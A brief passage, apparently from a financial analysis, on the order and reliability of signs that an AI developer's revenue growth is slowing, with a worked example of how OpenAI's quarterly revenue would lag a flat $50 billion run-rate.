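The order of these signs can vary. A developer that loses money from the start may have trouble raising funds long before its revenue slows, and a well-financed one may never have trouble. The early signs are also more often false alarms. For example, Amazon's marginal share has been below its current share for years, yet its revenue is still accelerating.

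The more reliable signs take longer to appear because quarterly revenue lags behind the run-rate. If OpenAI's run-rate stays at $50 billion through December, its fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. All of that increase would come from growth that had already happened by the end of September. If the run-rate then stayed flat through March, the first quarter of 2027 would be the first to show no growth, about six months after the run-rate stopped rising.
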